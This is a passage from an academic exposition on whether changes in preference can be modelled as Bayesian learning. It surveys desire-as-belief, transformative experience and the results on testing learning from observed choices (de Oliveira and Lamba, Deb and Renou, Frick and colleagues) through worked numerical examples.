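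Price's equation still allows only two grades, good and not good. Bradley and Stefánsson show that two are too few with an example in which your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard. You are 99 percent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and just as sure about Bob, but saving both is about twice as desirable as saving either alone. If desirability is the probability of being good, saving both would need a probability of about 1.98, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1. With six friends in the water, you could be at most one-sixth sure that saving any particular one would be good, since saving all six would be about six times as desirable.

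John Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this by equating desire with expected goodness. If someone is 99 percent confident that saving one friend has a goodness of 1, and equally confident that saving both has a goodness of 2, their desires are 0.99 and 1.98. The learning account uses the same formula if the hidden state θ is the true scale of goodness and u(x, θ) is the goodness of option x on that scale. Broome recommends his view to both followers and opponents of Hume.

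Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, proves that the proposal holds only in trivial cases if we add three further conditions that seem reasonable. Bradley and Stefánsson find the proposal consistent with decision theory as long as the content of a claim such as "A is good to degree 2" may vary. Allowing this seems a small concession if we measure degrees of goodness, like the value of news, from a zero that moves with our expectations.

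Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, show that even the original equation can hold in some cases. They describe each possible world by a factual state and an evaluative state, and suppose that the agent treats the two as independent. Learning a plain fact then never changes her beliefs about what is good, so desire as belief and Invariance can both still hold after she learns it. The colleague's tip causes trouble because it mixes fact and value.

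This rescue is of little use to a learning account. If facts never bear on value, nothing that happens to Blandine on tour or in a laboratory can teach her that music matters less than she thought. But Bradley and List also offer an alternative. If facts can be evidence about value, they argue, it is no surprise that learning A can change our evaluation of A, and we should give up Invariance. A learning account needs this option, which is compatible with Broome's formula.

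Hájek and Pettit describe another way to avoid Lewis's proof, which is to let the meaning of "good" depend on the speaker's state of mind. If "A is good" means "I approve of A", the proposition it expresses changes with the agent's state of mind, and the proof fails because it assumes a single proposition throughout. Lewis foresaw this reply and thought it "too easy". Accepting it also means giving up the learning account. If Blandine's two opinions were each about her own approval at the time, both were true when she held them, so she has discovered nothing.

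### Beliefs that change without evidence

Even if desires are expectations of goodness, a change in them may not be learning. Pettigrew gives three examples that separate the two ideas.

Effie is 20 and thinks it equally likely that a soldier's life has a value of 9 or of 1, so she values it at 5. By 30 she will be 90 percent sure of one view or the other, whether or not she enlists. She will then value soldiering at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. She thinks these two values equally likely, and their average is 5, her current valuation, so she meets the averaging condition.

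Fernando can sign a binding pledge to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to sign, but he knows that when he retires he will want the money to go to his children. If he expected to learn that his children had the better claim, he would already believe that they did. Pettigrew compares him to someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms and has no reason to believe they are floating in outer space, even though they know they will feel sure of it in ten minutes.

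Franklin, Fernando's partner, prefers health charities and expects to prefer educational ones by retirement. Unlike Fernando, he considers both views reasonable and expects to move from one to the other in a reasonable way. Pettigrew compares him to an investor whose evidence permits any probability between 0.44 and 0.47 for a stock-market crash, and whose own probability moves from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without the investor learning anything. The investor is reasonable throughout. But neither the investor nor Franklin has updated by Bayes' rule on a signal, so the learning account fails for both, even if Franklin's desires are beliefs.

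Pettigrew accepts some facts about value, for instance that the end of the world would be worse than a scratched finger, but he doubts that there are enough of them to determine a single true utility function. Such a function would have to specify whether physics is better than playing in a band, whether health is more important than education, and by exactly how much.

This is a serious objection to the view that people ought to choose by estimating one true scale of value, but it has less force against a learning account of how they actually choose. Blandine can revise her beliefs about a scale of value that doesn't exist, just as Haskell's agents can learn about economic regimes that don't. Her preferences would pass or fail the agreement condition whether or not the scale existed.

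### Fixed tastes and changing concerns

Stigler and Becker proposed stable, shared tastes as a working rule for economists. Richard Bradley's *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) examines the broader claim that we can explain behaviour in general as the maximisation of expected utility with fixed and universal tastes. Bradley compares three models. The first allows only the agent's information to change, the second also allows changes in her prior beliefs, and the third adds changes in her fundamental desires.

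The first model fits the diner who ate a dull meal and lowered her probability that the restaurant was good from 0.5 to 0.22. The second is named after Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Suppose the diner had a cold and was only 80 percent sure that the meal was dull. If her probability after a meal that wasn't dull would be 0.73, the rule gives 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.73, or about 0.32. The rule takes the 80 percent as given and doesn't require an observation that justifies it. If the diner simply stops caring about food, only the third model fits.

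Letting prior beliefs vary freely makes Becker's thesis easier to defend but much weaker. As the example of the two holidaymakers showed, we can often rewrite a difference in utility as a difference in belief. A music lover and a person who finds music pointless could share one utility function and have disagreed from birth about how good music is. Saying they have the same tastes would then tell us almost nothing about what either will do. An earlier paper, *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley 2007), treats a change of preference as a judgement, a matter of making up one's mind, rather than as the mechanical result of fixed desires and new information.

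In *A model of non-informational preference change*, Dietrich and List (2011) explain preference change without appealing to information. They treat each option as a point in a space with many dimensions, only some of which motivate the agent at a given time. Her preferences can change when different dimensions begin to motivate her, even though her beliefs stay the same.

For example, a tenant is choosing between a dark flat near her work and a sunny one further away. She has always known how much light each flat gets, but she thinks only about the commute, so she prefers the dark one. Then a friend remarks on how gloomy it is. Sunlight begins to matter to her, and she now prefers the sunny one.

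We can redescribe this as learning. Say the shorter commute is worth 3 to her, and sunlight is worth either 10 or nothing, depending on whether it matters to a good life. If she at first thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it matters, its expected value is 2, and she prefers the dark flat. If the remark raises the chance to 50 percent, the expected value rises to 5, and she prefers the sunny one.

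This account works only if the remark is evidence that sunlight matters. To raise the probability from 20 to 50 percent, the remark must be four times as likely if sunlight matters as if it doesn't. That is plausible if the friend is a good judge of homes, but not if any mention of the word "gloomy" would have had the same effect. The tenant must also have assigned a probability to sunlight mattering before she ever thought about it, and done the same for every other feature that might one day matter.

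In some cases, a desire cannot be redescribed as a belief about an unknown good. If the tenant knows that she cares about light every January and stops caring every July, her supposed belief about a fixed fact rises and falls predictably, which breaks the averaging condition. If she would choose the sunny flat for January even when asked in July, she has a steady preference for light in winter; otherwise, her taste has changed.

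### Transformative experience

The philosopher L. A. Paul has drawn attention to experiences that people can't evaluate until they have had them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit that people are said to "love or despise". Someone who has never tasted it can't learn from other people's reports what it is like or how much she will value it. Tasting it is epistemically transformative, because it gives her knowledge she couldn't have got any other way. An experience is personally transformative if it changes a person's core preferences. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that are transformative in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* uses the example of falling in love, which can be both.

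Paul objects that a person can't work out the expected utility of such an experience beforehand, because she doesn't know what utility it would have for her. Pettigrew discusses a reply called fine-graining, which divides the outcome into "I eat durian and love it" and "I eat durian and hate it". If three people in ten love the fruit and the rest hate it, and loving it has utility 1 and hating it −0.5, the expected utility of tasting it is 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05. She can calculate this without knowing what durian tastes like. Paul answers that a person who settles a major question by statistics about strangers isn't choosing authentically. That may be a good reason not to decide about parenthood this way, but durian is an easy case for the learning account, which can treat the taster's own reaction as the hidden state.

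Parenthood is a harder case. Pettigrew has seen friends come to value time with their children more than time with their friends. Some new parents say that holding their baby taught them the importance of family. The reason to believe them is that they treat their earlier view as a mistake. They can often say what they had overlooked, and they advise others as people who have learned something. A woman might value a child-free life at 6 and think parenthood is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, giving it an expected value of 5. If she has a child anyway and then values parenthood at 9, she has changed her mind about which life is better, just as she would if she had learned parenthood's value.

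The argument against this view is that many people know which way their desires will change. Suppose someone is certain that having a child would make her value parenthood at 9, but she still values it at 5. If she has the child, she can receive only one signal, and she already disagrees with the opinion it will give her. Suppose she is also certain that if she stays child-free she will go on valuing parenthood at 5. Then she can choose her future opinion, like a child who decides which parent to ask about a career. Parenthood can't be worth both 9 and 5, so she can't think that both experiences would teach her the truth.

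Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, is wondering whether to write a novel. The novel would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards and wish she had. If the higher standards were a discovery about literature, she would already know what they implied about her book and so would think less of it now.

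Another way to keep utilities fixed doesn't involve learning. Imagine someone who prefers lemon sorbet early in the week and dark chocolate ice cream by Friday. If you offer on Monday to bring her a tub on Friday, she should ask for chocolate. Pettigrew agrees that her values don't change, because she always values the pleasure of the taste. In the terms used so far, she has a fixed preference over whole histories.

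The same idea has odd implications for larger changes. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values fairly well, or a police officer. Police work would frustrate her now, but it would gradually make her value conformity more, and would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her today. If all she has ever valued is getting what she approves of at the time, she must join the police, however much it would change her. Pettigrew objects that this gives no weight to what she cares about today. The idea also rules out some projects that seem reasonable. Chinara badly wants to have written a book, but knows that she will stop caring about this as soon as she finishes one. She would never have what she wanted at the time, yet it would hardly be irrational for her to start.

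In Pettigrew's own proposal, a person counts as a group made up of her past, present and possible future selves, and she chooses by a weighted average of their utilities. Part of the reason is that fairness applies differently to values and beliefs. If I decide for a group whose members share my values, and I take account of all their information, no one can say I have treated them unfairly, but they can if their values differ from mine and I decide by my own.

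Under Harsanyi's theorem, a learner's utility is also a weighted average of later utilities, and we can recast the weights as probabilities. So a woman who gives equal weight to two selves she might become can make the same choices as a woman who thinks the two are equally likely to be right. But only the second woman would consider the self she doesn't become mistaken. Their choices can differ too if the first woman also gives weight to her present self. If Fernando does this, he could sign the pledge even though he is certain that he will later oppose it, whereas a learner in his position would not.

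## What one record of choices can rule out

The agreement condition compares what an agent prefers now with what it would prefer after each signal it might receive. In most of the cases so far, those other preferences were part of the story. For example, we know that Fernando isn't learning because Pettigrew stipulates that Fernando is certain to change his mind. Someone who just watched Fernando sign the pledge and regret it at retirement would see what he did after the evidence he got, but would have to guess what he would have done after other evidence.

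### Any switch can be learning

Suppose we see a diner eat at a new restaurant on Monday and at the canteen on Tuesday, and we know nothing else about her. We can explain her choices as learning if we assume that the restaurant is worth 1 to her if it is good and 0 if it is bad, and that the canteen is worth 0.5. Suppose also that on Monday she thought the restaurant was good with probability 0.6. She then received a signal that had a 20 percent chance of arriving if the restaurant was good and a 70 percent chance if it was bad. Her probability that the restaurant was good fell to 0.12/0.40 = 0.3, so she chose the canteen.

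This story also satisfies the averaging condition. The signal had a 40 percent chance of arriving, and without it her probability would have risen to 0.8, so the average is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6. We never see what she would have chosen at 0.8, so the record cannot contradict that part of the story.

We can do the same for any switch from x to y. Suppose x was worth G more than y before the signal, and y is worth L more than x after it. If the agent gave that signal a probability of q, the averaging condition requires x to be worth more than y by an average of (G + qL)/(1 − q) after the other signals. If we can choose the utilities, beliefs and signals, we can always add an unseen signal that meets this requirement.

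A longer record doesn't help. If the diner returns to the restaurant on Wednesday and to the canteen on Thursday, we can add a signal that raises her probability back to 0.6 and another that lowers it to 0.3.

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, prove a result of this kind for laboratory experiments in which people see signals and say which hidden state they think is most likely. If we don't restrict how subjects understand the experiment, every pattern of answers is consistent with Bayes' rule, including patterns that look like overconfidence or excessive attachment to old beliefs.

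For example, suppose a subject knows that an urn is equally likely to contain 70 percent or 30 percent red balls, and that the rest are black. An experimenter shows her three red balls from the urn, and she still bets that it is mostly black. If the balls were drawn at random, the probability that the urn is mostly red would be about 0.93. But perhaps she suspects that the experimenter picked the balls to mislead her, in which case three red balls may be a good reason to bet on black. She would find this harder to believe if she drew the balls herself. Shmaya and Yariv find that Bayes' rule becomes testable again when an experiment's design limits what subjects can reasonably suspect, as it plausibly does when the information is generated during the experiment.

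The problem remains even if an observer can see beliefs directly. Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, imagines an analyst who knows exactly what a large group of people believed before and after they received their signals. They all started with the same belief. What the analyst can test depends on what these people knew about the signals:

- If they knew how often each signal arrives, their beliefs must meet the averaging condition.
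- If they knew only which signals were possible, their starting belief must lie between their later beliefs.
- If they could be wrong even about which signals were possible, and there are finitely many hidden states, Bayes' rule forbids only one thing. They can't come to believe something they had been certain was false.

Molavi proves the last result by adding a signal that never arrives. Suppose everyone thinks a restaurant is good with probability 0.5, and afterwards half of them are at 0.6 and half at 0.73. The average is now 0.665. We can explain this by supposing that they all saw a 50 percent chance of a signal that would have lowered their probability to 0.335. The average of 0.665 and 0.335 is 0.5, so they have all followed Bayes' rule. Similarly, the agent that dislikes every topping it tries must have expected good toppings that it never found.

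### When the observer knows what the agent wants

An observer can rule out more if she knows the agent's utility function, as de Oliveira and Lamba (2025) show in *Rationalizing dynamic choices*. Their observer knows how much the agent values every sequence of actions in every hidden state, but she doesn't know its initial beliefs or what signals it received. She asks whether any beliefs and signals could have led it to act as it did.

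Many choices that look foolish pass this test. In one of their examples, a CEO can invest in a project in two rounds, each costing 1. If she completes both rounds and conditions are good, the project returns 4.

| | Don't invest | Invest, then pull back | Invest twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conditions | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| Bad conditions | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The CEO invests once and then pulls back. She may still be competent, even though she would have done better under any conditions by never investing. Suppose she first thought that good and bad conditions were equally likely, and expected to learn which they were before the second round. Investing in the first round was then worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5 to her, and half the time she would pull back afterwards.

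The opposite apparent mistake, continuing with a losing project, can be just as reasonable. De Oliveira and Lamba describe an employee whose task takes one round of effort if it is easy and two if it is hard. Suppose each round lowers his payoff by 2 and finishing the task raises it by 3. Working both rounds leaves him at −1 whether the task is easy or hard, so he would have done better to stay idle. But if he initially believed there was a 75 percent chance that the task was easy, he was right to start. When he then found that it was hard, he was right to continue, because a second round would lower his payoff by 2 but finishing would raise it by 3.

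Other choices fail the test. Suppose a firm must adopt one of two technologies. The better one will earn it 5 and the worse one 3, but the firm doesn't know which is which. It can decide now or wait, and waiting multiplies its eventual payoff by δ, a number between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.7, waiting will earn the firm at most 3.5. If the firm instead chooses today by tossing a coin, it expects to earn 4, whichever technology is better. So if we see it wait, no information could have justified the delay.

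The same argument works whenever δ is below 0.8, because 5δ is then less than 4. If δ is 0.8 or more, learning could explain the firm's choices. The firm may have thought the two technologies equally likely to be better and expected to find out which one was by waiting, which would make waiting worth 5δ.

De Oliveira and Lamba's theorem says when an argument like the coin toss exists. It uses what they call a deviation rule, a plan D that replaces whatever the agent was going to do with something else, possibly a lottery. The replacement at each date can depend on what the agent has done and was about to do at that date, but not on what it would have done later. No information can explain a sequence of actions a exactly when there is a deviation rule with two properties:

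u(D(a), θ) > u(a, θ) for every hidden state θ

u(D(b), θ) ≥ u(b, θ) for every sequence b and every hidden state θ

So the plan must improve on the observed sequence in every state, and must never harm an agent who was going to do something else. In the firm's case, the plan is "if you were going to wait, toss a coin and choose now". The CEO can't follow the plan "if you were going to invest and then pull back, don't invest", because when she makes the first investment she doesn't know whether she will pull back. She could follow "never invest", but that would leave her 2 worse off whenever conditions were good and she would have invested twice.

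One direction of the proof is short. If a deviation rule with both properties exists, an agent who sometimes chooses the sequence a could apply the rule to her own planned choices. She would never be worse off, and she would be better off whenever she had planned to choose a. Her original strategy therefore wasn't the best one, whatever information she had.

The other direction takes three steps.

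1. Replace each signal with a recommendation to do what the agent would have done after receiving it. If the agent was acting optimally before, obeying these recommendations is optimal now. Any combination of beliefs and signals then comes down to a single probability distribution over sequences of actions and hidden states.
2. Suppose no information explains a. Then for every distribution that gives a some probability, the agent could do better than obey by following some deviation rule. Different distributions might require different rules.
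3. The gain from deviating is linear in the probabilities and in the rule, and finitely many linear inequalities define the possible values of each. A result closely related to the minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that one rule works for all the distributions. It has to work even when almost all the probability is on some other sequence in some particular state, so it can't do any harm there.

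This also gives the observer a practical method, because she can search for the rule with a standard linear programme.

The theorem assumes that the agent's signals don't depend on its actions, which excludes the diner who learns by eating. Suppose the holidaymaker pays 0.1 for a weather forecast and then books the beach. If she would have received the same information anyway, booking the beach without paying would have left her 0.1 better off in any weather. Under the theorem, her payment would therefore be inexplicable. But paying makes sense if only buyers receive the forecast. When sun and snow are equally likely, an accurate forecast lets her choose a holiday worth 1, or 0.9 after the fee, while her best choice without it is the city, worth 0.6.

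Makris and Renou's *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) extends the theorem to information that depends on the agent's own actions. A deviation plan must now guarantee an improvement no matter what the hidden state is, when the agent first departs from the recommendations, or what recommendations follow. The holidaymaker has no such plan, because she may get no useful recommendation about where to go if she keeps her money.

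De Oliveira and Lamba prove that the test is also weaker for agents who dislike risk. If the firm's utility is the logarithm of its payoff, tossing a coin is worth the same to it as a certain payoff of about 3.87, so it could justify waiting at any δ above 0.775. An observer who assumed this firm was indifferent to risk would wrongly reject learning at δ = 0.78.

Passing the test is poor evidence that the agent follows Bayes' rule. De Oliveira and Lamba note, crediting the economist Andrew Caplin, that an agent whose beliefs violate the averaging condition could choose all the same sequences as a Bayesian if the two always agreed on which states were impossible. The test can detect a choice that no beliefs would support, but one sequence of choices can't show whether the agent's beliefs drifted in a predictable direction. Data on many people can rule out more. For instance, if many CEOs faced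 the same project with independent information, at most two-thirds of them could rationally invest and then pull back.

### When two people share their evidence

Outside the laboratory, observers seldom know people's utility functions. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, show that an observer does not need to know these functions if she sees several people choose based on the same information.

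Their main model has two options and two hidden states, and each option is better in one of the states. For example, an employer reads a job application and decides whether to offer an interview. She wants to interview applicants who would be productive and turn away the rest. If missing a productive applicant is three times as bad for her as wasting an interview, she should invite anyone whose probability of being productive is above 1/4. In general, her threshold is the loss from a wasted interview divided by the sum of the losses from the two mistakes. Employers with different losses can have different thresholds, so they may treat the same applicant differently even if they agree on how likely he is to be productive.

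Deb and Renou imagine two employers who receive the same six applications, three from men and three from women.

| Applicant | Employer 1 | Employer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First man | Invites | Invites |
| Second man | Invites | Rejects |
| Third man | Rejects | Rejects |
| First woman | Rejects | Rejects |
| Second woman | Rejects | Invites |
| Third woman | Invites | Invites |

Only Employer 1 invites the second man. If the two employers hold the same belief about him, that belief must be above Employer 1's threshold and below Employer 2's, so Employer 1 has the lower threshold. But only Employer 2 invites the second woman, so by the same reasoning Employer 2 has the lower threshold. Shared beliefs and fixed thresholds therefore cannot produce both decisions.

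Deb and Renou prove in their first theorem that their model of common learning excludes only this pattern, in which two people choose opposite ways on one occasion and swap their choices on another. To see why, suppose no such swap occurs. Then, for any two people, one chooses x every time the other does, so we can rank everyone by how readily they choose x and give lower thresholds to those who choose it more readily. On each occasion, we then set the shared belief above the thresholds of everyone who chose x and below those of everyone who chose y.

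The decisions about the three men contain no swap. They fit thresholds of 0.4 for Employer 1 and 0.6 for Employer 2, with shared beliefs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 about the three applicants. The decisions about the women fit thresholds of 0.6 for Employer 1 and 0.4 for Employer 2, with shared beliefs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Deb and Renou take this as suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination, meaning that at least one employer applies a different standard to men and women who seem equally productive.

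The table doesn't show which employer this is. Employer 2 might have a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, while Employer 1 has one of 0.4 for men and 0.6 for women. Or Employer 1 might treat everyone alike, while Employer 2 holds men to a higher threshold. And if the applications arrived in the order shown, one of the employers may have changed her standards halfway through, for reasons unrelated to gender. Each of these would be a difference in utility, which common learning can't explain.

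Supposing that one employer prefers unproductive applicants doesn't save the learning account. It would reverse all of her answers, which would remove the swap between the second man and the second woman. But both employers invite the first man and reject the third, so the reversal would create a new swap between those two. Deb and Renou prove that an observer who doesn't know which option anyone prefers in which state can still reject common learning if every such reversal leaves a swap.

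The restriction to two hidden states matters more. Suppose Employer 1 needs a programmer and Employer 2 needs a salesperson. The second man's application shows that he can program, and the second woman's shows that she can sell. The employers could then agree about every applicant's abilities, keep their standards fixed, and still make exactly the decisions in the table. Two states are enough only if both employers are looking for the same quality.

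### Private evidence

The test also fails if the employers have different information. Employer 1 may have heard praise of the second man from a former colleague, and Employer 2 may have met the second woman at a conference. We could then give both employers a threshold of 0.5 and suppose that Employer 1 put the man's chance of being productive at 0.6 and the woman's at 0.4, while Employer 2 did the reverse. If we can invent separate signals for each employer, we are again explaining one person's choices at a time, and any choices will fit.

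Deb and Renou also consider people who receive different signals but always agree on whether the news is good or bad. Suppose Ana and Ben, two members of a central bank's committee, vote each month on whether to raise interest rates, and both want to raise them if the economy is overheating. In the first month only Ana votes for a rise, in the second neither does, and in the third only Ben does.

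If they shared all their information, this swap would rule out learning. But suppose each votes for a rise only if their probability that the economy is overheating is above 0.5, and these probabilities change as follows.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

In the second month Ana and Ben both get evidence against a rise, and in the third month they both get evidence for one. They differ only in how strong they find it. If the swap had happened from one month to the next, this explanation would fail, because the same month's evidence would have to lower Ana's probability and raise Ben's. Deb and Renou prove that when the hidden state never changes, the weaker assumption rules out only an immediate swap like this. If the state can change between occasions, as it does when each one involves a new applicant, the assumption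 does not rule out any pattern.

### What the tests leave out

Even the test with shared information doesn't test Bayes' rule. The argument about the two employers depends only on their having the same belief about each applicant. It would hold equally well whether they formed that belief by reading the applications carefully or by sending every application to the same handwriting expert.

Any sequence of shared beliefs strictly between 0 and 1 could also have come from Bayes' rule. For example, if two people's belief in a fixed hypothesis falls from 0.7 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, they might have twice received a signal that arrives 30 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 70 percent if it is false. Deb and Renou therefore conclude that "Bayesian updating itself is not testable" in their setting. They add that the observer can't tell a fixed hidden state from a changing one. The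 beliefs might even have changed without any signals, because everyone knew how the state was likely to move.

A learning explanation for a change of choice therefore needs further assumptions before the choices could refute it. Consider the traveller who goes to New York after Washington and to Boston after Philadelphia. If we can invent any news for each journey, learning can explain her trips however often she repeats them. If we assume that she hears nothing relevant on the way and that her options are otherwise the same, two trips are enough to rule learning out. We could instead assume that a companion hears all the same news, that their client is in one of the two cities, and that both want only to go where the client is. Learning could not then explain their choices if the companion always chose the city she didn't.

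A failed test shows only that the learning account and the added assumptions can't all be true. If a firm waits when we assumed δ was 0.7, either it wasn't choosing as a Bayesian with the payoffs we gave it, or waiting costs it less than we assumed. De Oliveira and Lamba also use the example to estimate δ. They assume the firm is learning and infer from its delay that δ is at least 0.8. An analyst who estimates the cost of waiting this way can't then cite the same delay as evidence that the firm was learning.

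## Telling learning from habit in the choices of many people

An observer who follows many people can see whether those who bought something last week are more likely than others to buy it this week. If they are, the cause may be selection, as with the restaurant customers who already liked the spicy dish, or the first purchase may have changed them. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, trace this distinction back at least to the economist James Heckman, who warned in 1981 against attributing to past choices an effect that comes from lasting differences between people. Either case could involve learning, since a person's taste may be an estimate that she revises as news reaches her, and a purchase may change her by teaching her something.

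Suppose a shop sells ordinary and organic milk. Each week, the 20 percent of customers who are keen on organic milk have an 80 percent chance of buying it, and the rest have a 5 percent chance. These chances don't depend on what a customer bought before. Every week, 20 percent of customers buy organic milk (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05), and 13 percent buy it two weeks running (0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05²). So 65 percent of those who buy organic milk in the first week buy it again in the second, compared with about 9 percent of those who buy ordinary milk in the first week.

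Customers who buy from habit can produce the same record. Suppose they all start out alike, each with a 20 percent chance of buying organic milk. Buying it raises that chance to 65 percent the following week, and buying ordinary milk lowers it to 9 percent. No statistic computed from two weeks of purchases can distinguish this shop from the other one.

A third week of data would help tell habit from fixed tastes. If tastes are fixed, the order of purchases doesn't matter, and a customer who bought organic milk in only one of the first two weeks has a 39 percent chance of buying it in the third. If habit drives her choices and only the latest purchase counts, her chance is 65 percent if she bought the organic milk in the second week and 9 percent if she bought it in the first. But order also matters when tastes drift for reasons unrelated to purchases, because a recent choice is then better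 evidence of a person's present taste than an old one.

### Tastes that choices reveal but don't change

Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki therefore let tastes change over time in almost any way. At each date, a person chooses whatever has the highest expected utility for her. Her utility function may stay the same, drift or jump, but her own choices don't affect it. She knows her current utility function and the observer doesn't. The observer sees only how a large population divides after each history:

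share choosing y now among those who chose x before = P(y is best now | x was best before)

The past enters this formula only as evidence about people's tastes, so two histories that provide the same evidence must be followed by the same choices. Frick and colleagues identify two cases where histories provide the same evidence.

Suppose two shops have similar customers, and 80 percent of them buy ordinary milk in the first week. One shop sells only ordinary milk and one organic brand. The other also sells a second organic brand, but only that week. The second brand could have taken customers from ordinary milk only if they ranked it first, ordinary milk second and the usual organic brand third. Since ordinary milk has the same share at both shops, there are no such customers. The people who bought ordinary milk therefore have the same mix of tastes at both shops, so the same proportion of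 them must switch to organic milk in the second week. Frick and colleagues call this condition contraction history independence.

It rules out the "mere exposure effect", in which seeing an item affects people's later choices even if they didn't buy it. If 9 percent of the ordinary buyers switched at one shop and 15 percent at the other, no drift in tastes could explain the difference. Habit couldn't explain it either, because both groups had drunk the same milk.

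The other condition, linear history independence, involves lotteries. In an example from Frick and colleagues, parents choose between two schools and then choose after-school care. At either school they can use a private centre or keep the child at home, and School 1 also runs a cheaper programme. The private centre attracts 30 percent of the parents at School 1 and 20 percent at School 2. The two schools may attract different kinds of parents, which could explain this difference even though an extra option shouldn't make an existing one more popular.

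For a fair comparison, we would need to know what School 1's parents would do without the cheaper programme. If School 1 allocates its places by lottery, we can find out from the applicants who lost. Someone who prefers School 1 will apply whether her chance of a place is one in ten or nine in ten, so the same parents apply at any odds. The losing applicants' later choices therefore must not depend on the odds either. If 35 percent of them use the private centre when half of all applicants get in, 35 percent must also do so when only a tenth get in.

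Frick and colleagues prove that some process of changing tastes fits the data if and only if these two conditions hold, along with a continuity requirement and the standard conditions for random expected utility after each history.

The school lottery can also test the assumption that choices don't change tastes. The winners and losers all applied to School 1 and differ only by luck. If the school a child attends doesn't affect what parents want, winners and losers who later face the same options should choose alike, so a difference in their choices would show that experience has changed what they want.

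### Changing estimates and changing tastes

Learners are a special case of this model. Suppose each person has a fixed utility function u that she doesn't know, and ranks options by her current estimate of it:

uₜ(x) = E[u(x) | what she knows at time t]

She gets the news that changes her estimate whatever she chooses, as she would a weather forecast. Frick and colleagues compare her with a person whose tastes actually change and who correctly foresees how likely each change is. On any single date, the choices of a population of one kind can look exactly like those of a population of the other.

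Orders placed in advance can distinguish learning from habit. Suppose customers must order two weeks of milk at once, choosing organic or non-organic for each week. A learner who thinks organic milk is better expects, on average, to think so next week too, so she orders it for both weeks. She never strictly prefers a mixed order to both of the unmixed ones. Frick and colleagues prove that, among people who correctly foresee their own changes, learners and only learners meet this condition. They assume that there are two options, such as more money and less, that everyone always ranks the same way.

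The condition restates the averaging condition in terms of choices that an observer can see. An advance order shows how a customer ranks whole plans on a single date, so the observer doesn't have to put her utilities from different dates on the same scale.

For example, suppose a customer's tastes alternate between two moods. Organic milk is worth 1 more to her than ordinary milk when she is in an organic mood, and 3 less when she is in an ordinary mood. If she is in an organic mood this week, there is a 65 percent chance that she will be in one next week. On average, organic milk next week is therefore worth 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.4 to her, relative to ordinary milk. She orders organic milk for this week and ordinary milk for next week, which no learner would do. If organic milk were worth only 1 less in an ordinary mood, its average relative value next week would be 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3,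 and she would order organic milk for both weeks, as a learner would.

Advance orders are rare in practice. Frick and colleagues also have a test that uses ordinary week-by-week choices, for cases where today's choice doesn't affect what will be on offer tomorrow. It depends on the difference between two patterns that people might both describe as sticking with a brand:

- Consumption inertia: if some people chose x when y was also available, and they now have to choose between x and y alone, at least some of them choose x again.
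- Consumption persistence: if today's menu contains nothing new, x's share today is at least as high among those who chose x yesterday as among those who chose any other option.

Within the model, inertia holds exactly when the choices could come from learners. The reason is again the averaging condition, under which someone who values x more than y today can't be certain that she will value x less than y tomorrow.

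Persistence holds exactly when tastes are persistent in the following sense. For any set of utility functions that includes every mixture of its members, if a person's utility function yesterday was in the set, today's is at least as likely to be in the set as it would have been if yesterday's had been any other function.

Neither pattern implies the other, as three imaginary milk shops show.

| | Week-one organic buyers who buy organic in week two | Week-one ordinary buyers who buy organic in week two | Inertia | Persistence |
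|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A | 65% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Shop B | 30% | 60% | Yes | No |
| Shop C | 100% | 100% | No | Yes |

At Shop B most people switch, yet they could all be learners. Suppose those who bought organic milk thought it was worth 0.1 more than ordinary milk. News then raised this difference to 0.8 for 30 percent of them and lowered it to −0.2 for the rest, so the average is still 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.1. Those who bought ordinary milk thought organic milk was worth 0.1 less. If 60 percent of them now think it is worth 0.1 more and 40 percent think it is worth 0.4 less, their average is still −0.1.

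At Shop C, everyone who bought ordinary milk stops buying it. Persistence holds because ordinary milk's share is zero in both groups. But inertia fails, so the customers aren't learners of the kind in the model. They might still be learners of another kind, since Frick and colleagues assume that people's utilities change independently of one another, and a food scare would affect every customer at once.

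Inertia is a weak requirement. One loyal customer in a thousand is enough to meet it, because a large change of mind in a few people can balance small changes in many. The restriction to two options also matters. For example, a shopper thinks that either whole or skimmed milk is worth 1 to her and the other 0, with equal chances either way. Semi-skimmed is worth a certain 0.6, so she buys it. Once she learns which of the other two she likes, she will never again choose semi-skimmed from all three. But if she then has to choose between semi-skimmed and whole milk, there is an even chance that she will pick semi-skimmed.

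Shop A has the same record as the shop at the start, and either learning or persistent tastes can explain it. If tastes persist, for instance, each customer might keep her taste each week with probability 0.5625 and otherwise draw a new one, with a 0.2 chance of preferring organic milk. An organic buyer then buys organic again with probability 0.5625 + 0.4375 × 0.2 = 0.65, and an ordinary buyer switches to organic with probability 0.4375 × 0.2, or about 0.09. Frick and colleagues show that keeping or redrawing tastes in this way is nearly the only way to get persistence when next week's taste depends only on this week's and the overall mix of tastes stays constant.

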